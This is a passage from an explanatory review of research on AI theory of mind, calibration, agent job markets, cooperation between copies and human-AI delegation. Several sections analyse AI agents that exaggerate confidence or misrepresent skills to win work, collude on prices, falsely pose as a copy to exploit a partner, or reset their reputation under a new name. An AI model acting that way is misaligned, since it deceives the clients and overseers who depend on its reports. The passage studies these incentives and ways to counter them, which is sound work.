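The last row shows the gain from knowing the partner's intention and next action. ToM2Vec achieved about half of that gain. Training the model to describe the partner in words achieved much less, so extra training about partners does not alone explain ToM2Vec's improvement.

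The adaptive agent designed by Mu and colleagues gained only about four points in the tests by Sivakumaran and colleagues, far less than its original results would suggest. Mu and colleagues had built partners with fixed orders of theory of mind and a symmetrical kitchen where a mismatch in order was especially harmful because it led to deadlocks. Sivakumaran and colleagues used ordinary partners, which may not follow any one order, and kitchens that were not designed to cause deadlocks.

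The benefit extended to partners unlike the one in training. With GPT-5.4 as a partner, the trained agent's team scored 17.3 points more on average than a team with the untrained Qwen model. The improvement was smaller with a partner from the Gemma family.

The trained agent also answered questions about its partner more accurately. Each question had six possible answers, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. Accuracy rose from 53% to 62% for what the partner was trying to do, from 55% to 64% for its next action, and from 42% to 52% for what the partner believed the agent itself was trying to do, which requires an extra layer of reasoning. In a version of the Sally-Anne test, accuracy rose from 74% to 88%, but the untrained model did equally well when it reasoned three times and took the most common answer.

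The vectors also changed with new evidence, as a representation of several possibilities should. In one test, the partner started halfway between the onion and dish supplies. As it moved towards the dishes, the agent's vectors made reasoning about dishes more likely and reasoning about onions less likely. The test does not prove that this property caused the higher scores.

Outside the kitchen, the evidence is less consistent. In Hanabi, the average score rose from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25, but the advantage over training in words was not statistically significant. In negotiations between six parties with different preferences, the share that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%, but with only 100 negotiations, that increase was not statistically significant either.

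## Do these abilities still support cooperation when interests conflict?

The parties in those negotiations had different preferences, so each might have gained by misleading the others. In most of the earlier experiments, agents had no such reason to exaggerate. Collaborative self-play, for example, gave the whole team a single reward, so agents benefited from being honest about their uncertainty. Advisers do have a reason to exaggerate when a client pays only the one it chooses.

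Suppose two agents advise a client on a series of questions. On each question, each agent independently has a 50% chance of having a good view, which makes its answer right 90% of the time. Otherwise it has a poor view, and its answer is right 60% of the time. Each agent says it is "sure" or "unsure", and the client follows the one that says "sure", or picks at random if both say the same. An honest agent says "sure" only when it has a good view.

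| Agents' policies | Client's accuracy | How often the client chooses each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 82.5% | 50%, 50% |
| First always "sure", second honest | 78.75% | 75%, 25% |
| Both always "sure" | 75% | 50%, 50% |

If both agents earn a reward whenever the client is right, each does better by being honest, whatever the other does, because exaggeration always lowers the client's accuracy. If the client pays only the agent it chooses, each does better by exaggerating. Exaggeration raises an agent's share of the work from 50% to 75% against an honest rival, and from 25% to 50% against one that exaggerates. Both agents therefore end up claiming to be sure every time, and neither gets more work than if both had been honest. The agents still know when their view is poor, but the client can no longer benefit from this knowledge and does no better than choosing at random.

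### How people compete for influence

*Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017) put people in a similar position. A client was looking for a coin hidden in a black or a white urn. In each trial, the client chose which of two advisers to follow. The advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second, and the proportion of black squares gave the probability that the coin was in the black urn. Each adviser named an urn and stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Everyone saw both pieces of advice and then the contents of the urn the chosen adviser had named.

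Bayarri and DeGroot's mathematical model assumes that clients trust justified confidence and discredit advisers who are confident and wrong. Under this model, an adviser whom clients ignore should exaggerate, because a bold and correct prediction may win them back. An adviser whom clients already follow should be more cautious than the evidence justifies, because a bold mistake could drive them away. Social rank theory predicts the opposite, that people who feel excluded become timid and people with influence become bold.

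In three of the experiments, the participant was one of the advisers, and a program controlled the client and the rival. Participants generally overstated their confidence, and did so more when the client was ignoring them. This difference was small, and about a third of participants tended to do the reverse, which is what social rank theory predicts.

Advisers also compared themselves with their rival. The researchers scored each piece of advice by its confidence, with a plus sign if the advice was right and a minus sign if it was wrong. If an adviser was right with a confidence of 4 and the rival was wrong with a confidence of 2, the adviser led by 4 − (−2) = 6 points. The researchers kept a running average of these differences. Advisers exaggerated most when they were ahead on this average but the client had chosen the rival.

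That pattern also appeared in a fourth experiment, in which people played all three roles. Participants in the laboratory and the brain scanner exaggerated even though they received the same payment whether or not they were chosen. A later study, *Blend in or stand out*, replicated the earlier results using coloured lottery balls instead of urns.

An adviser who exaggerates at the right moment is using theory of mind, because the timing requires an idea of what the client currently thinks. Brain scans showed that activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region earlier research had linked to reasoning about other people's beliefs, varied with whether the client had chosen the participant as adviser. Here, self-knowledge and theory of mind helped the adviser gain influence but made the advice less informative.

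### When overconfidence wins contests

Hertz's advisers probably knew they were exaggerating, since the confidence they expressed changed with the client's choices. Dominic Johnson and James Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, showed that sincerely overestimating one's own ability can also be beneficial. In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource. Their capabilities determine who would win a fight over it, but neither is certain of the other's capability. Overconfident individuals do best if the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

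As a simplified example, suppose that winning a resource adds 10 to an agent's score and losing a fight over it subtracts 2. The stronger of two agents claims the resource 70% of the time and otherwise stays away because it is unsure of its rival. If the weaker agent judges itself correctly and stays away, it gains nothing. If it wrongly thinks it is the stronger one, it always claims the resource and gains 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 on average. If losing a fight subtracts 6 instead, the overconfident agent loses 1.2 on average and would do better to judge itself correctly.

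The weaker agent could also make this calculation and claim the resource while knowing that it would lose a fight. A false belief therefore helps only agents that won't claim a resource unless they think they can win it. Johnson and Fowler conclude that populations tend to become and stay overconfident under these conditions, even if this leads to financial bubbles and costly wars. A market that kept only the AI agents that won contracts might also produce overconfident agents, even if no developer wanted them.

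### Making exaggeration costly

A client can protect itself by comparing an adviser's past statements with the results. In the example with two advisers, an honest agent is right 90% of the time when it claims to be sure, while an agent that always claims to be sure is right 75% of the time. After 20 such claims from each, the client should expect about 18 right answers from the honest agent and 15 from the other. Chance could easily hide this difference, so the client needs a longer record.

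A client with no record to consult may still be able to check the adviser's reasoning. In their article on wise machines, Johnson and colleagues argue that the risk of exploitation would destroy trust if people could not assess what others tell them.

The client can also penalise confident errors. Suppose it pays 1 each time it chooses an agent, but deducts a fine $F$ if that agent claimed to be sure and was wrong. Against an honest rival, an agent gets the job 75% of the time if it claims to be sure and 25% of the time if it doesn't. Its expected earnings from claiming to be sure are

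$$0.75\,(1 - 0.4F) \text{ with a poor view}, \qquad 0.75\,(1 - 0.1F) \text{ with a good view.}$$

An agent that says it is unsure earns 0.25, whether its view is good or poor. If the fine is above about 1.67, an agent with a poor view does better to say it is unsure. If the fine is above about 6.67, even an agent with a good view does better to say so. Between these values, honesty is the best response to an honest rival.

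Fines work only if the client eventually learns the right answer and can collect the money. Damage to reputation is also a penalty, but it deters only agents that have a reputation to lose. In Hertz's experiment, the program that played the client took past errors into account, but advisers still exaggerated when it ignored them. An AI agent with a bad record might also be able to start again under a new name.

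### A labour market for AI agents

Clients who hire agents face the same difficulty, because they often cannot see how skilled an agent is. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025), a position paper, argues that agents in such a market will need two separate abilities, metacognition and strategic reasoning. The second includes making decisions against competitors, learning their strategies and using theory of mind to estimate their beliefs. In the paper's model, clients can't observe an agent's ability or effort, so they rely on reputation. Agents can use computing resources to study their rivals, which gives them more precise estimates than reputations alone. The paper warns that agents may misrepresent their skills to win work.

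Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, tested these abilities in a simulated market called AI-Work. Each round has four steps:

1. The market posts jobs, each with a type and a budget.
2. Each agent either bids for jobs or gives up the round to train one of its skills.
3. The platform scores the bids by reputation and price, with some random variation, and assigns the jobs.
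4. The quality of an agent's work depends on its hidden skill and changes its public reputation for that type of job.

Apart from the random variation, the usual score for a bid is proportional to

$$q^{0.6}\,x^{-0.4},$$

where $q$ is the agent's reputation from 0 to 1 and $x$ is its price as a fraction of the budget. For example, an agent with a reputation of 0.8 that asks for 90% of the budget scores 0.91. An agent with a reputation of 0.6 has to ask for less than about 58% of the budget to beat it. No agent can see its own skills or its rivals' prices, so it has to infer how competitive it is from the jobs it wins and loses.

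The researchers instructed some agents to consider their own competitiveness, their rivals and the state of the market, and their long-term plans before acting. In markets of 16 agents, all running on GPT-5 or following fixed rules, agents with these instructions won a market share of 14.3%. Agents that only reasoned step by step won 9.7%, and agents using ReAct, a standard method of alternating between reasoning and acting, won 9.3%.

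A further experiment tested every combination of the three instructions. The table shows the average market share, in per cent, with and without each instruction.

| Instruction | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Assess your own competitiveness | 10.2 | 14.8 |
| Consider rivals and the market | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Plan ahead | 11.1 | 13.9 |

Each instruction helped, and self-assessment helped most. Agents with all three won 18% of the market, compared with 7.5% for agents with none. Instruction length alone does not explain the gain. In a separate comparison, agents given the full instructions won 6.1% of the market, while those given instructions of similar length that divided the problem in other relevant ways averaged 4.2%, and those given irrelevant ones averaged 2.8%.

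This supports treating self-assessment and reasoning about rivals as separate abilities. However, in the main experiments, an agent's skill is a number that the simulation assigns and updates, so the agent isn't estimating what its underlying language model can do. In one example of good metacognition, an agent notices it has lost three bids despite a good reputation and concludes that it is less competitive than its reputation suggests, which is partly a judgment about its rivals. The researchers measured market share and profit, but not whether the agents' estimates of their skills were calibrated.

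The experiments also provide little evidence about honesty or cooperation. Agents submit prices but cannot make claims about their skills, so they cannot lie about those skills. They also compete for market share, so one agent's gain leaves less for the others. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that the same abilities could help agents manipulate their reputations, drive out competitors with very low prices or collude, but they did not study these behaviors in depth.

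The market's rules had large effects. With a fixed fee, an agent earns the same for good and bad work, though bad work damages its reputation. When pay depended on quality, the researchers' measure of benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on average. Agents also tended to train more, although this effect varied with the design of the reputation system. Paying for quality in effect penalizes overconfidence, because an agent earns little from a job it does badly.

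Separate reputations for each skill can also help agents divide the work. In markets of agents that acted at random, inequality was lower with 64 types of job than with one, because different agents could succeed at different jobs. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have equal shares and approaches 1 when one agent has everything, fell from 0.70 to 0.24.

Clients would not need to rely on agents' reputations if they could check every skill perfectly and at no cost. Chiu and colleagues expect that agents would then compete mainly on price, which might push prices down further.

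### Cooperating with a partner or exploiting it

Thinking about rivals helped agents in this market to win jobs from them. In a situation where both sides can gain, the effect of theory of mind depends partly on what kind of partner the agent faces. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, the agent's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
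| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each round is followed by another with probability $\delta$, and the partner cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous choice. An agent that always cooperates expects a total of $2/(1-\delta)$, while one that always defects expects $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$, so cooperation is better if $\delta$ is above 1/2. But if the partner cooperates regardless of what the agent does, a selfish agent should defect in every round. A selfish agent that predicts its partners well will therefore cooperate with a partner that retaliates but exploit one that always cooperates.

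AI-Work contains a similar dilemma, because each agent can win more jobs by undercutting the others, but all of them earn less per job if everyone does. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, winning bids late in the simulation fell from 71% to 61% of the budget on average. Agents also tended to train less. The experiment shows that more information about rivals can intensify competition, but it did not vary how well agents reasoned about those rivals.

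Language-model agents do not always compete in this way. Chiu and colleagues cite one study in which such agents colluded on prices and another in which they started a price war. Collusion is cooperation between sellers that raises prices for their customers. Even an increase in agreements can be hard to interpret. In the negotiations Sivakumaran and colleagues ran, the number of deals alone does not show whether agents trained to model their partners found better compromises or pressed weaker parties into accepting bad deals.

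### Treating one's own choice as evidence

An agent that meets a copy of itself may have a different reason to cooperate. Suppose two copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma once and cannot communicate. If an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and $p$ is the probability that the two choices match, it expects to earn

$$2p \text{ by cooperating}, \qquad p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p \text{ by defecting.}$$

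Cooperating earns more than defecting on average if $p$, the probability that the copies make the same choice, is above 3/4. If the copies always match, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If they match 60% of the time, cooperating earns 1.2 on average and defecting earns 1.8.

Whether an agent earns more by cooperating depends on how much its choice changes the probability that its partner cooperates. If this probability is $c$ when the agent cooperates and $d$ when it defects, cooperating earns $2c$ on average and defecting earns $1 + 2d$, so cooperating earns more only if $c - d$ is above 1/2. A high rate of matching choices doesn't guarantee this. Two agents that each cooperate at random 90% of the time will make the same choice 82% of the time, but neither agent's choice is evidence of the other's. Against such a partner, cooperating earns 1.8 on average and defecting earns 2.8.

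Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, developed a mathematical theory of agents that reason in this way. In standard theories, an agent treats its policy as separate from the world and learns about the world only from what it observes. An embedded agent instead considers possible "universes", each of which includes its own policy as well as its environment and any other agents. It predicts its own actions along with its observations. If $w(\lambda \mid h)$ is the probability it gives to universe $\lambda$ after a history $h$, then taking action $a$ changes this to

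$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) \propto w(\lambda \mid h)\,\lambda(a \mid h),$$

where $\lambda(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the agent would take this action in that universe. Considering cooperation therefore gives more weight to universes in which the agent cooperates. If the agent believes that its partner may be a copy, its partner is also more likely to cooperate in those universes.

In one of their examples, two identical agents play the game repeatedly without knowing that they are identical. Each cares only about the current round, so neither cooperates to protect its reputation or avoid retaliation. Each begins with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn at random. After $k$ rounds in which both defect, the probability that the partner is a copy is

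$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k},$$

where $m_k$ is the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in all $k$ rounds. This probability rises because matching choices are certain between copies but would be a coincidence between unrelated agents. It also equals $c - d$, so the agents should cooperate once it passes 1/2. The table shows what happens if $\alpha$ is 10% and $m_k$ halves in each of the first four rounds.

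| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability that the partner is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 18% | Defect |
| 2 | 31% | Defect |
| 3 | 47% | Defect |
| 4 | 64% | Cooperate |

Both agents switch in the same round because they are identical, and they cooperate from then on. If $\alpha$ is too low, they never switch. For example, if a third of all randomly drawn policies would always defect, $\alpha$ must be above 25% for them to switch. Meulemans and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should be fairly high, because a universe with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents, and agents should favour simple explanations.

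The theory also deals with the problem that each agent is predicting an agent that is predicting it. If the agents' initial beliefs give some probability to the universe they are actually in, their predictions of themselves and each other become accurate over time. Meulemans and colleagues call this infinite-order theory of mind because the agents need not stop at a particular depth of reasoning.

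This route to cooperation requires agents to be somewhat uncertain about their own actions. An agent that was certain it would defect would give cooperation a probability of zero, so it could not work out what its cooperating would be evidence of. The theory therefore requires agents to give every action a probability above zero.

An agent that is not a copy could exploit this reasoning by imitating its partner until the partner cooperates, and then defecting. It would earn 3 in that round, but the mismatch would reveal that it was not a copy, and its partner would go back to defecting. In a single game, the partner could not respond, so an agent could gain as much by falsely claiming to be a copy as by falsely claiming to be sure.

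The theory's agents are idealised, and no computer could run them exactly. They also rely on a shared source of predictions that already accounts for their reasoning about one another. Real agents can only approximate this ideal, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of the benefit would remain. Embedded agents can also get stuck with a false belief. If an agent believes that departing from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe, it may never try anything else and so never discover its mistake.

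### The causal objection

Meulemans and colleagues base their agents on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and its supporters reject the argument for cooperating with a copy because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice. Let $q$ be the probability that the copy cooperates, whatever the agent does. The agent then expects $2q$ from cooperating and $3q + (1 - q) = 1 + 2q$ from defecting. Defection always earns one point more, even if the agent is certain that the copy will make the same choice.

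A standard example makes the objection more persuasive. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Deciding not to smoke would be good news about one's genes but would not change them, and it seems foolish to give up something enjoyable just to receive good news. According to the causal theorist, an agent that cooperates with its copy makes the same mistake.

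Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory treats a choice as an intervention from outside the world, which they consider appropriate when an agent is separate from the system it is predicting. But an embedded agent's deliberation is part of that system, and a copy goes through the same deliberation. If the agent ignores this connection, it predicts its partner less accurately and gets 1 point instead of 2.

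The causal theorist can accept that pairs of cooperators earn more than pairs of defectors and still deny that this makes cooperation rational, because each cooperator would have earned 3 by defecting while its copy still cooperated. The evidential theorist answers that perfect copies never choose differently. They disagree about whether an agent should compare the outcomes its choice could bring about or the outcomes it can expect given its choice, and the payoffs alone don't determine which comparison is right.

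A developer who writes one policy for both copies can avoid the dispute. The developer's decision causes both choices, so even causal decision theory recommends a policy of cooperating with copies. This argument doesn't extend to agents from different developers, which may reason similarly without being identical. To cooperate for evidential reasons, such agents would have to be similar enough that each one's choice changes the probability of the other's cooperation by more than half. Otherwise they would need another reason, such as a binding agreement or the prospect of meeting again.

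## Do people and AI systems work better together when each knows its limits?

A person and an AI system working toward the same goal can still get poor results if they divide the work badly. Suppose they check insurance claims, half of them routine and half unusual. The AI is right on 95% of routine claims and 50% of unusual ones, while the person is right on 70% and 75%. The table shows the percentage of claims they get right under four arrangements.

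| Who checks the claims | Routine | Unusual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95 | 50 | 72.5 |
| Person alone | 70 | 75 | 72.5 |
| AI takes routine claims, person takes unusual ones | 95 | 75 | 85 |
| Each takes half of the claims at random | 82.5 | 62.5 | 72.5 |

If an AI delegates by confidence but is equally confident about every case, like the perfectly calibrated agent A in the first section, it can do no better than the result in the last row. If it recognised the kind of claim 80% of the time, the pair would get 80% right.

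### When the machine should hand over

Researchers call this problem learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that a system makes the fewest errors if it hands over a case $x$ whenever

$$P(\text{person right} \mid x) > P(\text{AI right} \mid x).$$

If the person's time is valuable, the difference between the two probabilities also has to be large enough to justify asking. In the example, the person is 25 percentage points more accurate on unusual claims, so the AI should hand these over unless the loss from taking the person's time is more than a quarter of the loss from an error.

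The rule requires an estimate of the partner's ability as well as one's own. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), the AI's own confidence is enough if its partner is equally likely to be wrong on every case, which is nearly true in the example. But suppose the AI is right on 80% of routine claims and 50% of unusual ones, and the person on 95% and 40%. If the AI hands over the claims it is least sure of, the person will get the unusual ones, and the pair will be right on only 60% of all claims. That is worse than the AI alone (65%) or the person alone (67.5%), even though the AI knows its own limits perfectly. If the AI handed over the routine claims instead, the pair would be right on 72.5%.

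Mozannar and Sontag also showed that developers should take the human partner into account when they train the AI. Suppose 60% of claims are routine, and the person is always right on those but right on only 60% of unusual claims. A simple model could be trained to reach either 75% accuracy on both kinds, or 95% on unusual claims and 50% on routine ones. The first model is more accurate alone (75% against 68%), but if the person handles the routine claims and the model handles the unusual ones, the second makes the better team (98% against 90%).

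The system has to learn both probabilities from past cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies how it can learn them while in use, when feedback from people arrives late and covers only some cases. More feedback can't solve the problem if the person relies on information the system doesn't have. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the best possible system then generally falls short of ideal delegation. For example, suppose an AI's diagnoses are right 80% of the time. A doctor is right 95% of the time with the half of her patients she has treated for years, and 55% of the time with the rest. If the system can't tell which patients she knows, it can only use her average of 75%, so it keeps every case. Accuracy would rise to 87.5% if she took the patients she knows, so she has to decide which cases to take.

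A program could instead combine both opinions on every case, but it would need an estimate of how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose the AI gives a tumour an 80% chance of being malignant, and a doctor also judges it malignant. The doctor is right 75% of the time, both for malignant tumours and for benign ones. If her evidence is independent of the AI's, the odds of malignancy rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%. If she relied only on evidence the AI had already used, the probability should stay at 80%. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a standard combination method that assumes independent evidence, using photographs that both people and a model had classified. The best-calibrated version of the model never gave the best combined predictions.

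### Results from mixed teams

In most experiments, the person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

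| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effects measured | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with its better member | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but the better of the two working alone would have done better than the team. The last figure for 2026 comes from only 171 effects, because most of the studies didn't test the AI alone. Results varied widely in both analyses, so neither average predicts how a particular team will do. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because chance tends to raise the higher of two measured scores.

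In the 2024 analysis, teams did better than their stronger member when that was the person (+0.46) and worse when it was the AI (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and equally accurate AI advice for different tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they reached 69%.

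A simple identity helps to explain the difference. If people override a share $o$ of the AI's answers, and on those cases people are right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$, then

$$\text{team accuracy} - \text{AI accuracy} = o\,(h - a).$$

People must have been good at deciding when to override the AI in the bird task and bad at it in the review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to trust themselves. That would mean people lacked this self-knowledge in the review task, though the analysis didn't measure it directly.

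Teams also did better at creating content than at choosing between options, though their gain over the better member in creative tasks (+0.19) was not statistically significant. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned parts of the task to each partner in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results compared with both people alone and the better member. This fits the theory of deferral, but studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The AI agents may also have misread some studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

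*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation by confidence more directly. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people answered questions on science, facts, long texts and deception. A program adjusted both sides' confidence using earlier results, then chose whose answer to use. On 952 new questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the answer most people chose was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination reached 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

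People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect delegation would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The program achieved very little of this possible gain because the AI's confidence did not reliably indicate when it was wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance (AUROC of about 0.5). The study used one small model and people without specialist knowledge, so experts might have added more.

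*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the AUROC for how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. Even at this level, delegating uncertain questions to a person can create unnecessary work. In one of the paper's examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. If it handed the withheld questions to a person, the person would have to answer many that the model had already answered correctly.

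### Sorting mammograms by risk

A large medical trial shows that sorting cases can still be valuable. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (The Lancet, January 2026). They randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

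Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers and ordinary screening found 73.8%, with the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists had 44% less reading, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Women screened with AI had fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76), but chance could explain this difference.

The trial compared the team with two radiologists, not with the AI alone, so it can't show that the team did better than its better member. It also doesn't separate the benefit of sorting from the benefit of help with detection. The AI estimated the risk of cancer, not its own chance of being wrong, and a radiologist still read every mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cautions that the evidence from randomised trials that AI helps find more cancers comes from one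 country and one AI system.

### What readers think a model knows

In most everyday uses, people judge how far to trust an answer by reading it, without a program to compare probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about reliability is lost when people judge answers this way. They used multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. For each answer, they calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible responses. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the calculated confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

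| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were wrong, but readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

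In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models begin by stating whether they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. The responses included a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were, appropriately, more confident in an answer when the model expressed more certainty. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers may therefore place too much trust in a model that explains every answer at length.

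The researchers simulated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence by selecting only the responses where the two already agreed. For example, they kept "I am not sure" only when the model's confidence was low. Readers' estimates for these responses were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers, though the models' own confidence mostly still did better. Because the simulation used existing responses, it doesn't show how people would react to a model that always spoke this way. They might learn to rely more on its wording, or stop paying attention to it.

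Matched wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. By the identity above, overriding the model lowered their overall accuracy by 0.18 × 6, or about one percentage point. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look up the correct one or ask an expert.

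Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's. The gain was 17 points on questions the AI got right, but only 5 points, which was not significant, on questions it got wrong. People improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions.

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can mislead a person who has other evidence. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. It might be right in 95% of those where a doctor's own impression agrees with it, and in 50% of those where she strongly disagrees. If she agrees in two-thirds of the cases, the average is 80%, but a doctor who strongly disagrees should trust the AI much less than that. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a proposal that would correct this by calibrating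 the AI's confidence separately for each level of the person's own confidence.

### A robot that asks for help

An AI that can't settle a question alone may be able to ask the person. An early system of this kind was KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In one example, a user tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot then takes four steps:

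1. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns each option a probability of being correct.
3. The program removes every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses earlier cases with known answers. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$. The program lists the probabilities that the model gave to the correct action in $N$ earlier cases, from highest to lowest, and takes the one at position

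$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 earlier cases and a failure rate of 15%, this is the 85th. A new case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its correct action has an 85% chance of reaching the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal one 0.35, both survive and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, only that option survives and the robot goes ahead.

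The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, because the statistical test controls the failure rate. A model that is worse at telling right options from wrong ones gets a lower threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen with a target success rate of 85%, the planner met the target with both Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, but it needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

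The guarantee applies to the average over many cases, so the robot may fail much more often on one kind of request than another. It also holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, the person answers correctly, and the robot perceives its surroundings correctly and can carry out the action. In the kitchen tests with PaLM 2, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

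A robot may also need to ask many questions to meet the target. In a test that involved sorting toy food in several steps, a robot chose correct plans in 76% of attempts, compared with 41% without help. But it asked at least one question in 92% of attempts, so the user could rarely leave it to work alone.

### Agents that ask clarifying questions

Current AI agents face the same problem in longer tasks, where the missing information may be harder to notice. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which models asked too few questions and often made up missing details. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, examines which kinds of missing information cause the most trouble. It contains 48 computer tasks, each in seven versions. One version is complete, and in the others the goal, the background information or the rules are either ambiguous or missing. Huang,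 Li and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with each of four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's tools and context), for 20,160 runs in total.

Unclear goals lowered the share of tasks the agents finished by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and received no reply. Unclear rules lowered it by only 2 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the intended rules fell by 73 points. The agents usually finished the work without noticing the limits on what they were allowed to do, or without asking about them. In some versions nobody had told them the rule, so to follow it they would have had to anticipate what the user would object to.

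To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked something with the average result for the complete version. If $J$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the average success with complete information, and $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, the estimated result is

$$(1 - C)\,J + C\,F.$$

By this estimate, answers would have allowed agents to finish much more of their work but would have prevented few of the violations, because agents usually hadn't asked a question in those cases. The estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that even a vague question brings back all the missing information. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so developers may be able to change this behaviour without training a new model.

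Simply asking more is not a solution. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, scores agents by combining the share of their questions that concern a real obstacle, $P$, with the share of obstacles that they ask about, $R$:

$$\frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

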